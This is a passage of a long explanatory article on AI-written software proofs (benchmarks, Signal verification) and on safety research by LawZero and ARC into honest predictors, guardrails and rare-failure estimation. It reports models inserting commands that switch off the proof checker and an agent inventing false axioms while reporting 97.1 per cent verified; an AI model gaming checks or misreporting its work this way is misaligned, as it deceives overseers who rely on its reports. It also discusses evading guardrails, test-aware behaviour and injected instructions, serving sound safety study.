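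The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, about half of them new. Nine models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages after every failure.

| Language | Specifications collected | Tasks in the main test | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
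| Verus, for Rust | 2,334 | 2,166 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 7,141 | 2,361 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Tegmark quoted 82, 44 and 27 per cent in a talk in November 2025, but didn't mention that these figures combine the results of nine models. Combining them is reasonable because the checker can verify a valid answer whichever model wrote it. But a user who wants the higher success rate may have to pay for all nine.

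The researchers reported another 4,006 Lean tasks separately because their specifications were weaker, and at least one model solved 42 per cent of those. They suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it deals with the limits of computer numbers, which can overflow. Lean's low score may be because the models were trained more on mathematics than on software.

The group reports that the success rate on the easier task of proving an existing Dafny program correct rose from 68 to 96 per cent in just over a year. The 96 per cent combines results from several models, while the 68 per cent is for one. The fairer comparison is with the best single model, which reached 89 per cent, still a large gain.

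The researchers also read a random sample of the successful answers. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that a model had translated poorly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of these answers, the proof was valid for a different task from the one intended. Some models also inserted cheats, such as a command that switches the checker off, which the researchers had to block one by one.

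The models tested are now more than a year old, so their scores probably understate what current models can do with small programs. The scores provide little evidence about large programs, because solutions to these tasks typically take fewer than 100 lines. Newer tests use real projects. For example, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench to test whether a model can complete and repair Lean proofs within an existing codebase.

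### Signal as the main test

The messaging app Signal has become the leading test of whether AI can verify software that people already use. WhatsApp uses the same encryption protocol, and specialists had been checking parts of it for years. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes work that began in 2023, when the company Cryspen helped analyse and improve Signal's defences against future quantum computers.

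In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, announced Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes it as a challenge to the community. The team plans to prove that the abstract protocol is secure and that individual functions in the code are correct, and then connect the two. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) says that people write the specifications and AI agents can write the proofs. Many specifications and proofs were missing at the launch, and Tegmark used the slides to ask the audience to help fill them in.

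One component, the curve25519-dalek library that Signal uses for some of its encryption, was further along. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* presents a proof of the library in Verus. The original proof took three people five months. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, produced a new one in 11.4 hours for $467. Their system, CryptoProver, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

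The two efforts aren't directly comparable. CryptoProver was given formal specifications of the library's guarantees to its users, along with a set of trusted facts about arithmetic, and had to produce everything in between. The researchers kept the earlier proof from the agent, but some of it could have been in the model's training data, since the foundation publishes its work. Even so, when the specifications already exist, a task that used to take months of expert labour now costs less than a day of a consultant's time.

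CryptoProver also verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. The proof covers the general version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors.

### How an agent faked its proofs

An early version of CryptoProver shows how such a system can go wrong. The researchers removed the proofs from curve25519-dalek, leaving 1,178 gaps for the agent to fill. After 52 hours of work and $1,452 in fees, the agent reported that 97.1 per cent of the library was verified. The researchers then audited the result by hand and found that 11 proofs relied on axioms, statements that a checker accepts without proof, which the agent had invented. All but one of these axioms were false for some inputs. In five other cases, a change that completed one proof had broken proofs elsewhere in the library.

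Verus had checked the proofs correctly each time, since a proof can be logically valid even if it rests on a false axiom. The agent's instructions had banned new axioms, but no program enforced the ban. One rule, a ban on changing the specification, was enforced automatically, and it held through all 451 rounds of work.

Sun and colleagues therefore replaced instructions with automatic checks wherever they could. Among other things, the finished system rejects new axioms, rechecks every file the agent has edited, and stops the agent from copying the old proof from the project's history. The model had been able to do the work honestly. When the researchers gave it a fresh start, it proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

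A company that buys proven software should therefore ask which axioms the proof uses and run the checker itself on the complete program. An AI's report that everything passed is not enough, and in this case even the checker's output for each separate file was misleading.

### Google DeepMind's proof of Signal's core code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a much larger result. Its system, AlphaProof Code, spent four weeks proving security properties of libsignal, the library that contains Signal's encryption protocol. The system's agents ran on the company's Gemini 4 Carbon model. They wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol and another 5.3 million on the machine instructions that carry it out, according to Tom's Hardware.

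The properties include keeping earlier messages secret after someone compromises a phone, and protecting later ones once the attacker has lost access. To test whether the system could also distinguish secure code from insecure code, the researchers put back two bugs that Signal had already fixed. The system proved that the altered code was insecure in both cases, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The system found no new flaws in the current code.

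UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* relays a report that DeepMind's project went faster because parts of the code had already been verified. DeepMind did not disclose what the work cost, so outsiders can't tell whether a nonprofit could afford to repeat it.

Libnanews' *Signal* reports that readers of the proof still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. Those lines are 0.4 per cent of the whole, and Lean checks the rest. But an expert reading 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours to read them carefully once. The proof also assumes that the basic encryption operations work correctly, and it covers one version of the library, for Linux on one family of processors.

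DeepMind's proofs do not cover the complete app, so Signal is not yet fully verified. Tegmark said in 2025 that his group was working towards a messaging app that was. Swarat Chaudhuri, a DeepMind researcher, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could extend to all software (The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*). DeepMind is releasing its specifications and proofs, which Signal Shot and other projects can now reuse.

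### Errors outside the proof

Signal has also had problems in the part that no checker covers. In *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal*, Truong, Terzo and Paterson (2026) found two practical attacks that break the integrity of its messages. Both exploit poorly documented features that earlier formal analyses had missed, much as the proofs for smart cards had left out power consumption.

Such omissions can last for years. The central part of the Signal protocol, the Double Ratchet, changes the encryption keys during a conversation. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) presents the first formal analysis to cover all of its features, including messages that arrive out of order. By then billions of people were using apps that contain it. Specialists needed this long for one of the most studied protocols in the world, so a company should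 expect gaps in the specification of its own payment system.

Errors can also enter between the program and the proof. Many tools translate the program into another language and verify the translation. Symbolic Software's *Applied Cryptography* lists five working exploits against encryption code whose verified model differed from the deployed program. DeepMind avoided this problem by verifying the compiled instructions, but that approach relies on a correct description of the processor.

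These remaining errors matter more as proofs become easier to produce. When a proof took years, the people writing it had time to notice a missing condition. An AI that finishes overnight will satisfy whatever specification it receives, and a company that orders a thousand proven programs has a thousand specifications to review. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of ARIA's money therefore goes to tools that help people write and audit specifications.

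### A guarantee for the program, not for the AI

A proof of this kind covers the software an AI has written, but not the AI itself. The shop can safely install a proven payment program even if a malicious model wrote it, but the proof doesn't limit what the refund agent writes to customers.

Tegmark proposes using the most powerful networks to discover new methods and write them down as ordinary programs, then deploying only those programs, with proofs, instead of the networks themselves. If Yoshua Bengio invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write the code and then verify it, rather than put him at the controls.

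This is convincing for rockets, because engineers can specify a safe flight path, but much less so for judging from a photograph whether a vase arrived broken. Nobody has a formal specification for that task, and any program that does it well may be too long for people to understand. Tegmark conjectures that networks will be able to turn more of their knowledge into code as they become more intelligent, but he offers no experiment that tests this.

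Verified software can also restrict an AI from outside. A company could use it to limit which files and network connections an agent can use. The agent could still misuse the access it has, for example by paying a refund to the wrong customer when it has permission to pay refunds.

The approach also depends on the frontier companies. Sun and colleagues used Anthropic's model, DeepMind used Google's, and ARIA gave up the chance to fund a separate nonprofit source of these abilities. The evidence from 2026 suggests ARIA was right about the technology, since commercial models now write proofs that would have seemed out of reach when the programme began. A dishonest model is a smaller problem here than elsewhere, provided that automatic checks cover the axioms and the whole program.

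Relying on the companies' models still carries two risks. The first is that a company can raise its prices or withdraw a model, and a nonprofit would then have to find another that writes proofs equally well. The second is that models also help to write specifications, and a checker can't tell whether a specification leaves something out. DeepMind's models helped to translate Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every statement. Ammann's open questions include how much the programme's success depends on the models being reliable and aligned, and whether it is safe to assume that they will remain steerable through 2030.

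## Can an AI be trained so that it has no reason to deceive?

A proof about a program holds even if a dishonest AI wrote it. But many questions have no proof to check, such as whether a vase arrived broken or whether an agent's plan would hurt someone. A company that uses AI to answer them has to rely on the AI's judgement. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit led by Yoshua Bengio, wants to build an AI that estimates the probability of each possible answer and gains nothing from how people act on its estimates.

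LawZero calls this system Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it as an alternative to building ever more capable agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added the mathematical argument, which sets out conditions under which training would rarely produce a dangerous system.

They trace the danger to the two stages of current training. A language model first learns to imitate human text, including text in which people pursue goals or lie. Developers then reward it for answers that evaluators like, so a false answer can earn a reward if it pleases the evaluator. For example, a shop's AI assistant trained on customer ratings might learn to promise that a late parcel will arrive tomorrow, whether or not it will. LawZero wants to replace both stages.

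### Separating claims from facts

Before training, software would rewrite the data so that every record is one of two kinds. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named source said something at a certain time. A page by the Flat Earth Society would therefore enter the data as something the society published, leaving the predictor to infer whether the earth is flat.

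The predictor should answer such questions by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each possible explanation and gives more weight to those that predict the data well. The result is the *posterior* probability. Suppose 2 per cent of vases arrive broken, 90 per cent of customers with a broken vase complain, and 1 per cent of the others complain falsely. Out of 10,000 customers, 180 complain honestly and 98 dishonestly, so:

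P(vase was broken | customer says so) = 180/278 ≈ 65%

The statement "the customer said the vase was broken" is certain, but "the vase was broken" has a probability of 65 per cent. A model that only imitates the shop's mail would learn to write that vases arrive broken, because customers write that.

No computer can add up every possible explanation, so a component called the Explainer proposes a few. When a record contains a claim, one of the proposed explanations must be that the claim is true. The predictor then estimates how likely each explanation is, and training adjusts these estimates according to how well the explanations fit the data. The predictor should therefore learn to answer factual questions even on subjects where nearly all the evidence is what people have said.

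Bengio and colleagues list what the rewriting step must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. Their design also rules out starting from an existing language model, so LawZero can't adapt one that a company has already paid to train.

### The accuracy argument

The training objective is a score, or *loss*, that reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior. Bengio and colleagues argue that as computation grows, the predictor approaches the posterior, and confident mistakes, such as answering "over 95 per cent" when the posterior is below 90 per cent, become rare.

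They prove that the share of questions with such mistakes tends to zero, but they assume that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask. Given that assumption, the proof takes only two lines. It doesn't show that any actual training method converges, or how much computation a given accuracy would need, so the guarantee is only asymptotic.

A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, because the posterior may be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is poor. The argument also assumes that the predictor will treat "the vase was broken" as a statement about the vase and not about what people would say. The main reason to expect this is that one fact can be the simplest explanation for what many independent sources wrote. This reasoning is plausible for broken vases and chemical compounds, but less so for subjects on which most sources repeat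 one another.

### Training that ignores consequences

The safety argument relies on a restriction called *consequence invariance*. Training may penalise a predictor for wrong predictions about the future, but it must not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers therefore can't choose between two versions by checking which one forecast better after release, because a version could score well by influencing people to make its forecasts come true. They may, however, record the effects of a predictor's answers as ordinary observations and use them to train a later predictor.

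The formal definition uses relabellings of the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a marker moves left or right along a number line. The published forecast of a step to the right becomes the true probability of that step, within limits of 25 and 75 per cent. A predictor could steer the marker towards +5 by forecasting a probable step to the right when the marker is below +5 and a probable step to the left when it is above, and every forecast would be accurate.

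Left and right are interchangeable in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor must pull the marker towards −5 on one side as strongly as towards +5 on the other. It can't bring the marker to +5 from every starting point, but it could always steer it to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, and nobody has analysed that.

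A partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors, which break the symmetry. The restriction therefore applies to the training process, and a separate argument is needed to show that this process rarely produces a dangerous predictor.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The designers first choose a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) These probabilities come from the posterior, so danger is judged by the best reading of the data.

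Bengio and colleagues then sort predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. At every step of training:

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The proof is that the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be higher. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the bound is 100 per cent, which rules nothing out.

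The theorem requires that C be finite and that training never produce a kind of predictor that had no chance of arising at the start. Meeting these conditions doesn't ensure that the bound is small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is otherwise just algebra and that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. The probability applies to each training run, so a company that trains ten predictors may face up to ten times the risk of getting a dangerous one.

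They expect C to be small because training gets no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many wrong answers that fit together, which might be rare. For example, if a predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and ten of those dimensions matter for the harm, those ten account for 1 per cent of the squared error on average. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for 10 per cent or more is below 10⁻³¹.

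### Ten wrong answers with one cause

Suppose that harm requires ten dishonest answers, and that 1 per cent of predictors give each one. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that give all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But a single flaw, such as treating every request from a manager's account as harmless, might cause all ten errors. If 1 per cent of predictors have this flaw, then 1 per cent give all ten. Even if the flaw causes only a tenth of the errors on each answer, the share is about 0.1 per cent, which is 10¹⁷ times the figure for independent errors.

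Bengio and colleagues give a similar calculation for a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To allow severe harm, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all of them happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this number only as an illustration and state that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R is the true share of dangerous predictors, however their errors are related.

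The example of ten answers does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that R could be close to 1 per cent, in which case the bound would be of little use. It may also weaken the paper's separate argument that R is tiny, which assumes that the dangerous share shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bengio and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely change the loss, as a flaw that affects only a few unusual questions might. Their objective must give some weight to questions about harm, which increases the flaw's effect on the loss, but that effect may still be slight if ten questions out of millions are decisive.

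Shared causes occur in today's language models. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite, reported that further training on one narrow task can make a model misbehave much more broadly. Those models learned by imitation, so a Scientist AI might not have the same weakness, but no one has tested this.

Researchers could try to refute the claim that R is small by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with a similar loss. If they found many, R would not be small. Finding none would prove much less, partly because R refers to networks with random settings, which almost never reach the low losses at which training ends.

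### The predictor as a guardrail

LawZero wants to use the predictor as a gatekeeper for other AI systems. The reservoir's gatekeeper needed equations and a limit in metres, whereas this one would learn its world model from data and accept a description of harm in ordinary language. For each answer that the system might release, it would:

1. estimate the probability of H if the system releases the answer;
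2. estimate the probability of H if the system withholds it;
3. withhold the answer if the first log-odds exceed the second by a set threshold or more.

If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. LawZero (2026) plans to check the actions of other companies' agents in a similar way. Like the reservoir's gatekeeper, this check would need a safe fallback.

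Small increases in risk can also compound. A threshold of 0.1 permits an answer that raises the odds of harm by 10 per cent, and 50 such answers could together multiply the odds by 117. The rule for single answers therefore doesn't ensure that the guardrail would keep the total risk within its limit, even if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that it would, and they leave methods for dividing a total risk budget between answers to future work.

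### When the true theory starts with little weight

A posterior probability is an average over theories, and an average can hide a minority theory that predicts disaster. An earlier paper dealt with this by consulting the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proposed the following guardrail:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
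2. Keep each theory that holds at least a fraction k of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives, and block the action if it exceeds the limit.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this figure never falls below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs, provided that:

k < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

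The proof uses a supermartingale, as do the certificates for systems that involve chance. The supermartingale here is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability, and on average it never rises as data arrive. If the true theory starts with a probability of 1 per cent, this quantity starts at 100, so its chance of ever reaching 2,000 is at most 100/2,000, or 5 per cent. The true theory's posterior therefore always stays above one in 2,000 with at least 95 per cent probability, and in that case a guardrail with k just below one in 2,000 will always consult the true theory.

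If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a billion, k must be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the same guarantee to hold. The guardrail then has to include theories that are almost certainly false, and any one of them can block an action. If the true theory has a prior of zero, no amount of data can raise its probability.

Very low priors are a realistic concern because the prior suggested in the 2026 design favours theories with short descriptions. If each extra bit halves the prior, a true theory that is 30 bits longer than its rival starts with about a billionth of the rival's weight. Thirty observations to which the true theory gives twice the probability would close that gap, but the two theories may agree on everything seen so far. For example, "this agent is honest" is shorter than "this agent is honest until it controls real money", and records from before that point fit both equally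 well. A predictor could therefore report the posterior faithfully and still badly underestimate the danger. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover this failure, because it measures danger by the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues tested the 2024 guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. The software had to work out which of 1,024 equally likely rules set the payouts, and each game lasted at most 25 pulls. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with k near 0 blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. With k near 1, it blocked few pulls and the machine exploded often. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the ordinary average. A 95 per cent guarantee requires k to be below about one in 20,000, which is low enough to lose most of the reward even in this simple game.

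### Predictions that change what they predict

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) pointed out that an AI that only answers questions still affects the world through its answers. The paper assumed that the AI already wanted to escape, and one of its designs restricted the AI to a short list of answers thought to be safe. LawZero hopes to train a predictor that never develops a wish to escape.

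Forecasts can fulfil themselves even if the predictor has no goals. Suppose a bank's depositors ignore any forecast that puts its chance of failing below 50 per cent, and the bank then has a 2 per cent chance of failing. If the forecast is higher, they withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 95 per cent. Both "2 per cent" and "95 per cent" are accurate once published, so accuracy alone is no reason to choose one over the other.

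Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor estimate what would happen if the system published each possible number. Separate code then chooses among the forecasts that would prove accurate, using a written rule such as "prefer the one with less risk of harm". If none would, the code can publish the one that comes closest. This addresses the fear of a hidden choice well, because an auditor can read the rule. But the predictor must be able to predict how people react to its forecasts, and there is little data on this before release. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small examples of self-fulfilling forecasts and adding the results to the training data.

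### What the model knows but doesn't report

A network might internally represent a danger correctly and still output a low probability of harm. Researchers call the task of extracting such information *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must express its reasons as ordinary statements, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. A false conclusion would then be inconsistent with some of those probabilities, and training penalises inconsistency.

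They accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may hold information that it can't express in words. Finally, they argue that a hidden process would still have to produce many coordinated wrong answers, which they expect to be rare. This argument therefore depends on the same unmeasured R.

### Errors that an agent can search for

Computing the exact posterior is usually impossible, so every real predictor will deviate from it. Bengio and colleagues recommend using wide safety margins and declining to answer when uncertainty is high. These measures work well against random errors, but an agent under supervision may search for errors it can exploit. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 100,000, an agent that submits a million different harmful plans will get about ten approved.

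The rarity argument doesn't help here, because it covers harm that requires the predictor to coordinate its own mistakes, and here the agent does the coordinating. The 2024 paper listed such loopholes as an open problem, and the 2026 argument excludes hostile queries. Bengio and colleagues do expect some resistance to instructions hidden in documents, because the predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" as a sentence that someone wrote. An operator could also shut an agent down after a few rejected plans, which would make loopholes much harder to find. For a guardrail on untrusted agents, this gap matters more than the chance that the predictor is deceptive.

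### Agents built around the predictor

An AI that only estimates probabilities doesn't act, and most companies want AI that does. LawZero would put the planning into separate code that people can audit, or into an untrusted model whose actions the guardrail checks. Hatfield-Dodds's objection that users can turn a question-answering tool into an agent applies here too. Bengio and colleagues agree that a system containing the predictor may be an agent even if the predictor isn't.

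The safety argument covers only the danger that a single predictor develops hidden goals of its own. It doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, several predictors that interact, people who misuse honest answers, or harm from honest mistakes. It also no longer applies if developers later train the predictor on the results of its own actions, a common way to make an AI better at using tools.

LawZero goes further on its home page, where it describes Scientist AI as "eliminating the risks caused by misalignment". The 2026 argument doesn't support that claim. LawZero was more careful when it announced the paper in July, calling the result a formal case that rests on assumptions.

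### What LawZero has tested

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. In November 2026, LawZero listed one experimental study among its research, which used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence of a text, either by switching some signals off or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence was affected. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

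Developers sometimes switch signals off at random during training, so a model that notices this might be able to tell when it is being trained. The finding supports LawZero's worry that a model could behave differently under test, but it doesn't test LawZero's remedy. No results from a Scientist AI prototype turned up elsewhere. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components" of Scientist AI, which LawZero was still developing in December.

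Some of the assumptions could be tested without a complete system. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking a predictor about the same claim both as a fact and as something a source said, and checking that it distinguishes between them on subjects where the training data contained only what people said. They also suggest retraining an existing language model on rewritten data with the new objective, to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

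## Can understanding a network's internals put a bound on its rare failures?

A failure with probability p occurs about once in 1/p random trials, so testing can't realistically confirm a rate as low as one in a billion. But a network's parameters already determine which inputs trigger the failure, so an estimate based on those parameters could be more informative than any feasible number of trials.

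The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a US nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, is trying to produce such estimates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three rates separately takes about 3 million samples, while estimating the catastrophe rate directly would take about 10¹⁸.

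As with the errors of LawZero's predictor, a single shared cause could make the true probability far higher. Three million samples could easily miss such a cause, so researchers have to look for it in the network itself.

### Estimates that change as researchers find more structure

ARC's method, the *heuristic explanation*, starts by presuming that the parts of a computation are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. Suppose a network gives a bad answer whenever neurons A and B are both active, and each is active on one input in 1,000. If the neurons are presumed unrelated, the estimated chance of a bad answer is one in a million. If a researcher then finds that both neurons respond to the same word, the estimate rises to about one in 1,000. It falls again if a later neuron turns out to cancel their combined effect.

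A valid proof that the rate is at most one in 1,000 would still hold after any such discovery, but it would first have to account for every possible interaction. A heuristic explanation can give an estimate much sooner, but the estimate can be too high or too low. It is therefore not a sound upper bound, and is weaker than the certificates engineers use for systems involving chance.

ARC wants its estimators to be "mechanistic", a word it hasn't formally defined. The main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network with n yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 on each of 100 random tests. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator whose explanation suggests an average output of 0 would instead estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, because the tests change its estimate only for the 100 inputs it has checked.

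This rule protects against a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. But if the output 1 means harm, the same rule gives an estimate of almost no harm even when all 100 of 100 tests produce harm. ARC believes that a network that always outputs 1 must have a short explanation, and that an estimator given that explanation would produce the right answer. Until someone can show that an explanation is complete, a company would be wise to compare the estimate with the results of ordinary tests.

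### The experiments of 2024

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests four methods of estimating how often a transformer's top prediction will be a particular text fragment. The models had one, two or four layers, and their inputs were random strings from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs per source. They chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to measure such low probabilities.

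Two of the methods use importance sampling, which works as follows:

1. Software looks for inputs that make the target output more likely.
2. It draws samples from a new distribution q that favours those inputs over the original distribution p.
3. It weights each hit by p(x)/q(x). If the new distribution makes an input 10,000 times as common, a hit on that input counts as 1/10,000.

The other two methods extrapolate from the network's internal signals and don't need to find any input that triggers the event. One records the signal just before the output in many ordinary runs and splits each signal into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent, pairs every first part with every second part, and calculates what share of the resulting artificial signals would produce the target. With 65,536 runs, there would be about 4.3 billion of these signals. The other fits a bell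 curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The two importance-sampling methods performed best. The pairing method came third, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every target. On larger models, the better importance-sampling method was the one that accounted for how fragments in the input interact.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails if the search doesn't find a triggering input. Their example is a network that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output bits as random gives an easy estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. A secret trigger phrase could be just as hard to find, though a failure estimate for random messages wouldn't apply to messages from a fraudster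 who knew the phrase.

The outputs in these tests were also much simpler than the failures that worry people. A developer can block a single fragment with a filter, but a harmful plan may contain thousands of fragments and involve actions in the world.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues the search-based route with a splitting method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. An event with a probability of one in a billion, for example, might be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before. This makes the search more gradual, but the software still has to find inputs that cause the event.

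### Beating sampling on random networks

After the 2024 experiments, ARC turned to simpler networks about which it could prove results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying by weights and applying a function such as ReLU. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs are random noise from a bell curve. The task is to calculate the network's average output without running it.

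For a single ReLU whose input z follows the standard bell curve, this takes one line:

average of ReLU(z) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

Estimating the same number to within about 1 per cent by sampling would take some 21,000 samples.

For a whole network, ARC uses *cumulant propagation*. Bound propagation carries the range of possible values from layer to layer, whereas this method carries cumulants, which summarize how likely the values are. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The software calculates how each set of weights changes the cumulants, approximates the effect of each ReLU, and returns the average output.

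Bell curves are a good starting point because every neuron in a wide random network adds up many small contributions. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error target, their best method needs fewer calculations than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU.

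| Hidden layers (256 neurons each) | Best methods compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | error about 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | error about 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | worse than sampling once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The errors here are mean squared errors. The comparison counts arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code for the hardware.

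Wu and colleagues also tested rare events in four-layer networks by estimating how often a value would exceed a high threshold. Using the computation needed for 5,695 samples, their method had a typical error below 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. Sampling with the same computation would nearly always return zero. Their method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

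This is the best evidence so far that a network's structure can reveal failures too rare to find by sampling, but it is still a weak guarantee. The theorem is asymptotic, and it bounds the squared error averaged over all random networks of a given shape. A particular network could be an exception, and the method doesn't give an upper bound on that network's true failure rate.

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd then invited outsiders to improve on these results for deeper random networks, 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a digest of the first phase that an entrant compiled with the help of a language model, suggests that sampling remained the most accurate approach. It reports that one team cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77 per cent, but that this error was still about eight times that of a rival method that ran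 the same networks on carefully spaced inputs. The organisers hadn't yet announced results on the hidden test networks.

The contest is to estimate average outputs, which sampling does well, so it doesn't settle whether sampling would also win on rare events at 32 layers. But ARC's own test of rare events used networks with at most four layers.

### What changes when a network has been trained

Training is meant to create structure, which makes the bell-curve approximation fail. A trained network may depend on a particular combination of ten neurons that a summary of pairs and triples leaves out. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the network learned.

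ARC compares its progress to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would update the explanation after every small change that training makes to the weights. ARC wants software to track the network throughout training and record each new structure as it forms, rather than examine only the finished network. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights had been trained.

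In his 2026 overview for ARC, ARC researcher Mike Winer writes of problems with learned or unusual structure that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag".

ARC would also need a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for random noise but not for customers' messages. Winer proposes learning the distribution of inputs from samples while analysing the model mechanistically. He argues that training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, whereas nobody has shaped nature to fool them. This argument is reasonable for weather or photographs, but less convincing for a shop, where some messages come from fraudsters trying to fool the agent.

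To catch a model that behaves well until it controls real money, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution so broad that it gives at least a tiny probability to every situation the model could face in use. The estimator would be used to check for any chance of catastrophe across that distribution. Someone would have to define "catastrophe" strictly enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident on a nonsensical input. ARC's plan therefore needs a specification too, and Winer says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what a model should be aligned to.

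### Turning an explanation into a proof

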